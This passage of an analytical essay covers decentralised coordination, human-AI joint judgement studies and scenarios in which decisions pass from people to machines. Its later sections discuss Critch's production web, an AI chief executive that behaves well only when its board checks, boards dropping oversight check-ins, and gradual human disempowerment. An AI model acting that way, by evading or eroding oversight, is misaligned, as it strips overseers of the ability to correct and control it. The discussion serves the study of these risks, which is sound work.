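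The third idea is the metasystem transition, a term the computer scientist Valentin Turchin used in 1977 for the evolution of a higher level of control over previously independent parts, as when single cells became animals. As parts specialise, they become more efficient but also more dependent on each other, so they need closer coordination, which lets them specialise further. Nervous systems went through a series of such transitions, from simple reflexes to fixed combinations of reflexes, then to learning and thinking. In 2007 Heylighen thought the web, whose links people still made by hand, was about to start learning.

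Heylighen and the social scientist Donald Campbell concluded in 1995 that humanity was not yet a superorganism, meaning an organism made of organisms, like an ant colony. The main obstacle to that transition is free riders, who take the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Heylighen hopes that pressure to conform will help. In a group whose members communicate closely, the majority tends to impose its rules on the minority, and a free rider is usually a minority of one. Groups with more cooperative rules then outcompete the rest. But this last step needs competing groups, and a single worldwide society would have no competitors. Heylighen also cites the evolutionist John Stewart, who argues that even a selfish warlord will learn to suppress cheating because he gains when his community thrives. That may be true, but it relies on a central ruler, so it doesn't explain how a system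 could coordinate without one.

### From a wish to a cab

Heylighen gives the example of a cab ride. A woman thinks, "It's time to go home." A device that reads her brain activity, or a computer in her clothing, detects the wish and her location (sensing). Software connects the wish with her home address (interpreting). A software agent compares the available cabs and picks one that is quick and cheap (deciding). The cab collects her and drives her home, and the fare leaves her account (acting). The brain link was speculative in 2007, but a few taps on a phone now do nearly the same thing.

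The loop that regulates copper can also work for cabs. When hundreds of people leave a concert at once, fares near the hall go up, more drivers head there, and fares come down. A driver doesn't need to know about the concert, because the task arrives as an offer with a price. Other tasks in a global brain would arrive as a visible gap, like a missing fact on Wikipedia, or as a contract. People would also supply the wishes that set the system in motion and do the tasks nobody had automated yet.

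An example of a contract is a hospital hiring a cleaning firm instead of employing its own cleaners. Heylighen explains this with the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in whatever it controls. Hospital managers can't match the variety of what happens on every ward, so they should tell the firm which rooms to clean and to what standard, check the result, and leave the method to the firm. The firm can serve many hospitals without being subordinate to any of them. Heylighen expects hierarchies to flatten as organisations become more capable, and individuals to have a wider choice of occupations and less supervision.

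The claim about supervision doesn't follow. The cleaning firm gains autonomy from the hospital, but it may watch its cleaners more closely than the hospital did. The argument from Ashby's law is also closely related to Hayek's objection about capacity, so it too becomes weaker as AI lets managers keep track of more.

### The individual and the collective

People have long compared society to a body to keep others in their place. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa is supposed to have calmed rebellious plebeians by telling them that if the hands rebelled against the other organs, the whole body would die. Critics on the left complain that such comparisons justify the status quo, and defenders of free markets object to treating individuals as cells of a collective, which reminds them of Stalin.

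Heylighen replies that the Soviet economy was unlike an organism because it lacked feedback. Orders went down from the top with little regard for their effects. A collective in which everybody thought alike would be inefficient, because a system needs varied parts to deal with a varied world. Even an ant colony finds more food if some ants wander off the trail. He admits that a connected world needs common rules, but compares them to traffic laws, which take away the freedom to drive on either side of the road but make it possible to drive almost anywhere. Unlike cells, people can also change jobs. He argues that integration mostly restricts dictators and robber barons, because organisations that depend on one another find it harder to dominate.

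This is a good answer to the charge that the global brain is Stalinism in disguise. It is weaker as a promise of freedom, because it values diversity for making the system work better and so gives no reason to protect diversity that doesn't. It also conflicts with his solution to free riding, which relies on majorities imposing their beliefs and morals on minorities. He could reply that people need to conform only on a few basic rules, but the pressure to conform may not stop there. Schneider makes the related point that cells lose some freedom to act when they combine into a larger organism, while the organism becomes more efficient.

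Heylighen sees no reason why the system shouldn't let people drop out, as hermits or in monasteries, as long as they endanger nobody. He expects few to do so, because they would give up medicine, comfort and company.

### Who owns the network

Nobody controls a system without a centre in the sense that nobody decides results like next year's copper price or which pages a billion people will read tomorrow. But the owner of a platform can change the rules that lead to these results. For example, nobody plans the traffic after a concert, but the company that runs a cab app decides whether its list starts with the cheapest cab or the one that pays the highest commission.

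Heylighen saw part of this problem. He expected worldwide competition to leave some industries, such as computer operating systems, with a single supplier. He also noted that people tend to choose whatever they come across most often, so a small lead can grow until one standard drives out the rest. His network still has a place for central authority. He accepted that markets need a government to deal with pollution and speculative bubbles, partly because voters can replace a bad government but not the world market.

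His argument that mutual dependence prevents domination works only if the dependence is mutual. In an article finished in January 2025, Schneider writes that Google handled about 92% of searches, and that someone whose colleagues edit everything in Google Docs cannot really avoid the company. Google can do without that person much more easily. Schneider therefore distinguishes a "leashed in" global brain, which an organisation controls, from an autonomous one that has developed goals its owners did not choose. She regards the older picture as utopian.

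She also describes a case in which the owners lose control without anyone else gaining it. Each company can correct its own AI system, as Microsoft did after its Bing chatbot behaved erratically in February 2023, but no company has authority over what happens when its system interacts with those of its rivals. Schneider worries that such interactions could produce a larger system with harmful behaviour of its own, and that researchers might be unable to tell where it began and ended. Her main experimental example is a game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI's programs learned to hoard objects to gain an advantage over the other team. The game is evidence that competing programs can find strategies nobody taught them, but it is very different from rival companies' services merging into one system. She also accepts that a global brain may already exist unnoticed, which makes the idea hard to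 test.

### Markets of AI agents

In a more recent version of coordination without a centre, AI agents trade and negotiate on people's behalf. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call a set of linked digital markets of this kind a "sandbox economy". They ask whether somebody designed it or it grew without a plan, and how permeable it is, meaning how much it and the ordinary economy can affect each other. Unless something changes, they expect a large and highly permeable one to arise by accident. If it were completely permeable, AI agents would be taking part in the existing economy.

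One of their examples is a holiday booking. Two people want the same hotel room on the same date, and each has an agent that knows what else its user wants. Suppose the room is worth 30 credits more to Anna than her second choice, and 50 credits more to Ben than his. Anna's agent can let Ben have the room in return for a payment from Ben's agent, and no planner needs to know either user's preferences. If the payment is 40 credits, each user comes out 10 credits ahead, and Anna's agent can spend the credits on something she cares about more.

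Any payment between 30 and 50 credits would leave both better off, so bargaining skill determines who gets most of the gain. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. A few credits on one hotel room hardly matter, but agents may negotiate far more often than people do, and people who could afford only a weaker agent would keep getting slightly worse deals.

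Speed is the other danger. In a March 2007 paper, Heylighen described it as a loss of friction. When goods, money and information move more easily, markets correct shortages faster, but panics and computer viruses also spread faster. He thought the faster correction might explain the low inflation and surprisingly stable growth of the "new economy". A worldwide financial crisis began months after the paper came out. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs far simpler than today's AI agents are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. A similar crash in a permeable agent economy could spread to the ordinary economy before anybody could react.

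Tomašev and colleagues suggest restoring some of the friction by giving agents a currency of their own, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. They would keep some connection between the agent economy and the human one, because an isolated agent economy would be useless. They would also like to design markets around public goals, though someone would have to choose those goals.

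No single company or government can decide how permeable the agent economy becomes, because that depends on everyone's choices. A bank that restricted its own agents to a separate currency might lose customers to banks that didn't, and it would still suffer if those banks' agents caused a crash. Limiting the risk would therefore take an agreement among many companies and governments, although a narrower one than Max would need.

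## How well people and machines decide together

In any global management system run jointly by people and AI, both would often have to judge the same question, such as how much wheat a region will need or whether a patient has cancer. Where a question has a right answer, researchers can test whether the decision needs both by comparing a mixed group with its best member working alone. If that member is more accurate alone, it would have been better to let that member decide.

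### When more judges help

Suppose that n judges estimate next year's wheat harvest and a planner averages their estimates. Each judge's typical error is σ (sigma), and none of them leans high or low on average. The correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ (rho), which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average's error, meaning its typical error squared, is then

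σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The variance of the sum of the judges' errors has n terms of σ², one for each judge, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each judge paired with each of the others. The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the sum's variance divided by n², which equals ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Only the second term shrinks as more judges join.

If each judge is typically wrong by 10 million tonnes, the average is typically wrong by this much:

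| Number of judges | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 8.4 |

With a correlation of 0.3 between judges, a hundred of them do about as well as three or four independent ones, and another 9,900 add almost nothing.

Wide use of the same few AI models raises the correlation between errors. Two offices that ask the same model get much the same mistakes, and rival companies' models have learned from much the same text. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* that language models from five companies agreed with one another more often than with physicians, especially when both were wrong. People who read a model's answer before forming their own may also copy its errors. If ten thousand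 town councils ask one model about flood risk, they are relying on something closer to a single judge, so they can all go wrong at once even though no central body decides for them.

Buying models from different suppliers may help less than it seems. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, recall a 1986 experiment that put 27 independently developed versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. One explanation is that some cases are hard for everybody.

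AI doesn't always make people's errors more alike, though. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Majority votes among them raised that to 70.5%, but would have reached 75.6% if their errors had been independent. People who had AI help during the task were more accurate, and their remaining mistakes had less in common, possibly because the AI removed mistakes that most of them shared.

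Combining a weaker judge's estimate with a stronger one's can improve accuracy if their errors differ enough and the weaker estimate gets the right weight. If a machine's typical error is 6, a person's is 10, and the errors are independent, a plain average of their estimates has a typical error of 5.8, barely better than the machine alone. Giving the person about a quarter of the weight reduces it to 5.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the plain average is worse than the machine alone, at 6.6, but the best weights still reduce the error to 5.7. When the correlation reaches 0.6, which is the machine's error divided by the person's, the best weight for the person's estimate is zero.

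### People who take the machine's advice

In most experiments, a person sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Over 95% of the comparisons in them worked in roughly this way. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of individual scores, so that results from very different tasks can be compared. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium to large difference, but 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

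People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI, beating people alone by 0.46, but they fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One research team found both patterns with the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI.

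Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read papers and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and the pattern is much the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone.

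Explanations from the AI made no detectable difference in the earlier experiments, but in the newer ones people who received them gained more. In the newer experiments, combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled different parts of a task, which only three of the earlier experiments had tried. The studies differ in many other ways, so these patterns don't establish that explanations or a division of labour caused the gains. The three researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

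Part of the trouble is that people have to judge the advice as well as the case. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure that avoids this. One person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated the procedure using over 41,000 earlier judgements on skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfakes, rearrests and other subjects. It beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

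The gain came from cases in which the first person was wrong and the AI was right, about 21 in every 100. People who saw the AI's advice switched to it in only 34% of these cases, while tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71%. In about 13 cases in 100, the first person was right and the AI was wrong. Advised people did better here, rejecting the AI's answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for tie-breakers. Overall, tie-breaking gained about eight correct decisions per 100 cases and lost about four. The procedure works only if the AI is usually right and the people are reasonably competent. In the hotel-review data, where unaided people were right 51% of the time, AI advice with an explanation sometimes did better than tie-breaking. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it isn't always as accurate as the AI alone.

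The people in these datasets lost most by rejecting good advice. The meeting report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a similar result for 227 radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one measure, but it didn't improve their average accuracy, because they gave its readings too little weight. People also make the opposite mistake of following bad advice. In a randomised trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, physicians who received incorrect AI recommendations lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, even after 20 hours of training in using AI. Telling people to trust AI more, or less, would reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

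### Doctors and language models

Medicine has some of the clearest tests of how well people and language models decide together, and the early results were discouraging. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 trial in which physicians with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

To improve collaboration, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, set up a version of GPT-4 to diagnose a case, compare its assessment with the physician's and comment on the disagreements. They tested it with 70 American physicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who gave their own first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract. Its score was not significantly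 different from either group's. The design closed most of the gap between physicians working alone and the AI, but there is no sign that the physicians improved on the AI's average score.

The trial also shows how easily an AI's second opinion can lose its independence. The researchers had told the AI to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer. But in 58 cases they examined afterwards, its answer included every diagnosis on the physician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. When the AI answers second, its agreement is therefore partly repetition, and is weaker confirmation than it appears.

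Zöller and colleagues collected separate judgements from physicians and AI models and combined them by formula. They took 2,133 written cases from an online platform, with 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians, and gave the same cases to five models from 2023 and 2024. A diagnosis earned a full point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. The researchers weighted these points by how accurate physicians, or the model that produced the list, had been on other cases, then added up the points for each diagnosis. Groups that mixed physicians and models were more accurate than physicians alone or models alone.

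Adding one physician's list of diagnoses to a model's list improved the results for all five models, although four of them were better than the average physician. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and in those cases an individual physician named it about a third of the time. Physicians and models tended to make different errors, so their lists overlapped more on correct diagnoses than on incorrect ones.

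This is the best evidence that a weaker human judge can improve a stronger machine. But the platform's editors may have chosen cases for their educational value, and nobody had to act on the combined answer. The models are also old. Zöller and colleagues found that the best model gained the least from adding people, so a much better model would probably gain even less.

A test with a newer model fits this expectation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants questions on science, facts, long documents and deception. On the main test set, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority of the participants 49.9%. People did better on only one of nine sets of questions, a deception-detection test called Hidden Agenda, where they scored 83.3% and the model 81.7%. A program that chose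 between the two answers by comparing how confident each side was reached 69.3%, 0.4 points above the model alone.

In 8.9% of cases the people were right and the AI was wrong, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed correcting. The participants were not specialists. Experts might have corrected more of the model's mistakes, but they would still have needed a way to find them.

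A hospital could measure whether its doctors and an AI model make mistakes on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues propose recording both answers separately before the hospital adopts the model. In their made-up example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The doctor's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases. The 1.5% in the example is about twice that. The model could still catch most of the doctor's mistakes if somebody can tell which is right when they disagree.

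Proving independence would require a large audit. Suppose the hospital accepts a model only if the audit gives confidence that shared errors are less than 1.2 times as common as they would be by chance. With the error rates in this example, a truly independent pair would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits of 20,000 cases. The hospital would have to repeat the audit for each new version of the model. As far as Amoei and colleagues know, nobody has published such an audit from a hospital that was about to use a language model.

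### Forecasting contests

Forecasting matters more to a planner than most medical diagnoses do, and it is practical for researchers to study because nobody can look up the answers in advance. In contests run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, professional forecasters and AI bots estimate the probability of events such as a company filing to sell its shares before a certain date. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines each side's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and scores the two teams against each other once the outcomes are known.

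In spring 2025, the team of ten professionals led the bots by 20 points per question. A year later, its lead was 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points that summer. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94 times in 100. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring.

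In the spring contest, the best forecasting bot alone finished 4.51 points behind the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2 points, but larger teams did worse, and all 274 bots together trailed by 12.08. Correlated errors would explain why adding bots soon stopped helping, but not why it then lowered the score. The drop more likely came from the extra bots being weaker forecasters.

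ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in past forecasting contests. On questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events, an AI system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast for the first time. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

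Metaculus compared the two teams but did not combine their forecasts, although equally good teams like these gain the most from combining. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging the forecasts would cut the typical error by about 13%.

The harder questions in managing an economy are conditional ones, about what would happen if the government took a particular action. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but he lists conditional forecasts as a remaining challenge. Whether food prices will rise next year is a traditional question. A minister deciding whether to close a port needs one forecast of prices if she closes it and another if she leaves it open. Only one of those will happen, so the other forecast can never be checked. An AI with an excellent record of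 predicting what will happen might therefore still be a poor guide to what she should do.

### Decisions about values

A forecaster might tell a town that closing its high street to cars would cost shops 4% of their sales and prevent thirty asthma attacks a year. No later event will show whether the health benefit was worth the lost sales. Decisions about values have no correct answer to check against, so a group of people and AI cannot be right more often than its best member, as it can with diagnoses. Researchers can still ask whether people accept the outcome and whether they think the process was fair.

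The best-known experiment of this kind tested the Habermas Machine, an AI system designed to write a statement that a divided group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people should settle public questions by exchanging reasons as equals.

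First, each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model reads the opinions and drafts several possible group statements. A second model uses each member's written opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes, a method subject to the known paradoxes of voting, and shows the leading drafts to the group. The members then rank the drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The language model uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, which go through the same selection, and the members vote again.

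The trials involved 5,734 people. In one trial, a randomly chosen member of each group also wrote statements on its behalf, and the others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Participants rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards. The successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population produced similar results.

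A 56% preference is a modest win, especially against amateur mediators. A professional might have done better, but could not serve thousands of groups at once. People may also endorse a statement because it is vague, so agreement is an ambiguous measure of success. For example, everyone in the town might accept that it should "balance the needs of shoppers and residents" without deciding anything about the cars.

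The machine is named after Habermas, who wanted people to give one another reasons and answer objections, but these participants exchanged messages with the machine instead. They might reach agreement without learning why others disagreed. Tessler and colleagues also acknowledged that the system did not check facts, moderate the discussion or keep it on topic.

Later work has asked whether people would want to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, described either AI-run or human-run public discussions to a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany. Those who read about AI were less willing to participate and expected the discussion to be worse. They were reacting to a description, and might change their minds after trying an AI-run discussion. But if the reluctant people stayed away from a real assembly, its statement would represent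 only those who don't mind AI. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues argue that AI could ease the conflict between including many people, treating them equally and giving them time to deliberate, but they say much of this has yet to be shown.

### What a person adds to a better judge

Even if AI becomes the better judge on most questions that have a right answer, people may still know things that it doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of a source by itself from its marginal value, which is what it adds to a source the decision-maker already has. The paper applies this distinction to an AI that assists a person, but it also applies to a person who assists an AI. Suppose an AI that reads medical records correctly predicts whether a patient can safely go home in 80 cases out of 100.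 A nurse alone is right in 60, and the two together are right in 88. The nurse is the worse judge but still adds 8 correct predictions, perhaps because she knows things that aren't in the records, such as that one patient stops taking his tablets whenever his son is away.

Once she types this into the record, however, the AI has it too. Her advantage lasts only as long as she keeps learning things before they reach the record, or knows things that patients would tell her but not a database. A better AI would reduce her contribution if it got those 8 cases right by itself, but not if it improved only on cases the two of them had been getting wrong together.

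A person can also help by making different mistakes from the machine's, but on average this becomes less useful as the machine improves. If their errors are independent, a person with a typical error of 10 can reduce a machine's error from 6 to 5.1. If the machine's error falls to 2, the same person can reduce it only to 1.96, which would hardly justify her salary. A better reason to keep her is that she might prevent rare disasters that averages hide. If every hospital uses the same model and an update makes it miss a new kind of infection, a second copy of the model will miss it too, but a nurse might catch it. To do so, she has to form a view before she sees the model's answer, and she needs enough practice without the model to judge well. Both take time on the great majority of days, when the model is right.

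Consent is different because it does not depend on who judges better. A surgeon may know far more than a patient about whether an operation will succeed but still needs her permission to perform it, and a perfect AI surgeon would too. For the same reason, a town can reasonably want a vote on its high street even if a machine could predict the result. Consent also requires that the patient be able to refuse and understand what she is agreeing to, which rules out approving machine decisions without real scrutiny. In the Habermas Machine, the second model predicts how the members will rank the statements, but the members still do the ranking. If the predictions were good, a version that skipped the members' ranking would often produce the same final statement, but the members would not have agreed to it.

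## Why decisions might pass from people to machines

A hospital that wants its nurses to catch an AI model's rare mistakes has to pay them to judge cases independently, even on days when the model is right. A rival hospital that stops paying for this will have lower costs on almost all of those days. Several writers think that most large decisions could pass to machines through many small savings like this one, each of which seems sensible, without any AI system seizing power or anybody choosing the result.

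### The production web, step by step

Andrew Critch's production web is an unusually detailed story of this kind. The first version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with software that reads a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff and even settle quarrels without them. Companies in nearly every industry buy it and use it to replace managers, sometimes including the chief executive, while companies that hold back fall behind.

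The most automated companies negotiate faster and can handle more deals at once, so they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, until the group needs nothing from companies outside it. One company in the group develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with "very generous retirement packages".

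At this stage life is getting better for most people, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail to audit. Competition cases against the companies are also hard to win, because they depend mainly on showing harm to consumers, who are not worse off.

Roughly speaking, each company aims to maximise production in its own industry. Its real aims are encoded in a large, unreadable network of numbers that developers tuned years earlier to produce good business results. By the time people agree that these aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies' factories and cannot shut them down. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

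Critch then changes the details to show that the ending doesn't depend on them. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. In the fastest version, automated trading organisations do business with almost every major company by day 150, and they win over the public by giving away houses.

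Critch calls a pattern like this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and she catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Persuading everyone to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person to leave the group. Similarly, repairing or closing one automated company would achieve little while the pressure to produce faster remained, because its rivals would take over its business. Critch therefore wants agreements that reduce this pressure, as well as better-designed AI.

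Keeping people in the process doesn't necessarily help. Critch also imagines two hostile countries, each with an AI system that watches for an attack by the other. In one version the system retaliates by itself, and in another it alerts a team of people who have public orders to retaliate. A malfunction starts a catastrophic war in the first version and also in the second, where the team acts on what the system reports.

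### Why an aligned company would stop serving its owners

In the comments on Critch's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how the shareholders could end up with nothing. He argued that a company whose AI did what its owners wanted would also automate everything, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as its rivals, then give the proceeds to its owners or spend them as they wished. The owners need oxygen too, so an aligned chief executive would put as much effort into protecting the air as into building factories. If it saw a catastrophe coming, it would explain the danger to the board. Christiano concluded that the AI systems in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary way, so the remedy is to align them.

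Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that treating a number very close to 1 as if it were 1 is dangerous. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Suppose that an automated chief executive keeps 99.99% of its alignment with the board at each decision. After 1,000 decisions it has about 90% left, after 10,000 about 37%, and after 100,000 almost nothing. This model is crude, because it assumes that every error pushes the company further from what the board wants and that nobody corrects the errors. If the board corrected all the accumulated errors after every 1,000 decisions, alignment would never fall below 90%.

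A lot depends on whether the board keeps meeting with its AI chief executive, and Critch thinks it would not. At first the board holds regular check-ins. Then its members notice that these slow the company down, and they tell the AI to act without them. The AI may warn them that its decisions will suit them less well, but they tell it to go ahead. All the boards wish the others would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it.

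Suppose the boards of two rival companies each value the coming year at 10 if both companies keep their check-ins. If only one company drops them, it wins business from the other, so its board values the year at 12 and the slower company's board values it at 5. If both drop them, neither gains on the other and both have less control, so each board values the year at 7. Dropping the check-ins is better for a board whatever its rival does (12 instead of 10, or 7 instead of 5), yet both boards would prefer 10 to 7, so this is the prisoner's dilemma again. The boards could escape it with a binding agreement, but Critch notes that antitrust law is an obstacle, since competitors who agree to slow down can look very much like a cartel.

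Christiano disagreed that this chief executive was only slightly misaligned. If it behaves well only when the board can check, and understands that its actions will lead to the owners' deaths, it is in his view a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. Another commenter suggested that the two men might have different check-ins in mind. Critch may be thinking of check-ins that take a small team a couple of days, whereas Christiano may expect them to become much harder as AI grows more capable. If Critch is right that check-ins are quick, a law requiring them would be a small burden on companies, which makes his own scenario easier to prevent.

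Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought that governments would step in. A few powers, chiefly the United States with its allies and China, have authority over most of the companies that matter. Honest AI advisers would warn these powers' leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was about to die. Shulman thought that such advisers would remove most of the risk, although he allowed that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous gambles. Critch was less confident. In 2021 he estimated a 10% or greater chance that rival cultures would gradually loosen their control of technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3% at most.

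Christiano and Shulman seem to have the stronger argument about extinction. It is hard to see why AI systems that tried to serve their owners and were good at forecasting would let them suffocate. But the argument about check-ins doesn't depend on extinction. Boards could drop their check-ins one by one and end up with much less control than any of them wanted, while everyone stayed alive and most shareholders got rich.

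### What it costs to look after people

Christiano also doubted that companies interested only in growth would quickly displace other companies. Owners who spend part of their income on human welfare reinvest less, so their wealth grows more slowly than that of rivals who spend nothing. But the difference can be small. He gave the example of an owner who saves 95% of her income in a world where the average is 99%. He wrote that her share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

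If growth is proportional to the savings rate, her share falls by less than Christiano's figure, which strengthens his argument. When the economy grows by a factor of G, her wealth grows by G to the power 0.95/0.99. If the economy grows 10,000-fold, her wealth grows about 6,900-fold, so she keeps 69% of her original share. The economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold before she lost half of it.

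The result changes a great deal for people who save less:

| Savings rate | Growth in own wealth while the economy grows 10,000-fold | Share of the economy kept |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900 times | 69% |
| 75% | 1,100 times | 11% |
| 50% | 105 times | 1% |
| 25% | 10 times | 0.1% |

Christiano put the world's current savings rate at about 25%. If people kept saving at that rate while their rivals saved 99%, they would become ten times richer but lose 99.9% of their share of the economy. To keep most of their share, they would have to live on a twentieth of their income. That would reduce their spending to a fifteenth of its current level until growth made up the difference. Christiano would presumably reply that they wouldn't have to wait long in an economy growing this fast. He also pointed out that taxes usually transfer far more from high savers to low savers than the gap in his example.

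The calculation assumes that reinvesting more is the growth-minded companies' only advantage. They might also save money by using AI that isn't properly aligned, which Christiano considered a more serious worry. The calculation also leaves out people who live entirely on wages, since they own nothing to reinvest.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues start from those wages. They think that economies, states and cultures treat people fairly well largely because they need people, and that AI could end the need. Their argument consists of six claims:

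1. Economies, states and other large social systems now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, by acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
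5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one makes the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and in the end even to keep themselves alive.

Implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. A customer in a rich country can count on finding one because farmers, shippers and baristas all need an income, whether or not they care about her, and she can pay for it because she earns an income too. Most of the American economy works this way, since consumer spending makes up about 70% of output.

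Much of people's explicit influence also depends on their being needed. A strike works only if the employer can't do without the strikers, and a boycott only if the company wants the boycotters' money. Even governments that seized property and murdered their own citizens had to keep enough people working and fighting for them, which set some limit on what they could do. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would remove this limit.

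Employers would have several reasons to replace people, even if no employer wanted to weaken human influence. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that didn't, as in Critch's story. Training a human expert takes years, while a company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power. Companies that employ people must also follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay payroll taxes, and few such requirements apply to AI.

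Expectations can have a similar effect before the AI is ready. Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, a study of generative AI at work, recall that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned medical schools to stop training radiologists. Had the schools listened, hospitals would eventually have run short of radiologists and had to rely on AI whether or not it was good enough, so the forecast would have helped to fulfil itself.

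The argument may exaggerate how much people's influence depends on their usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich countries keep paying their pensions, partly because pensioners vote and own property. But younger people pay for those pensions, and they expect to be old one day. If nobody's work were needed, everyone would be in the pensioners' position, with only votes and property to rely on.

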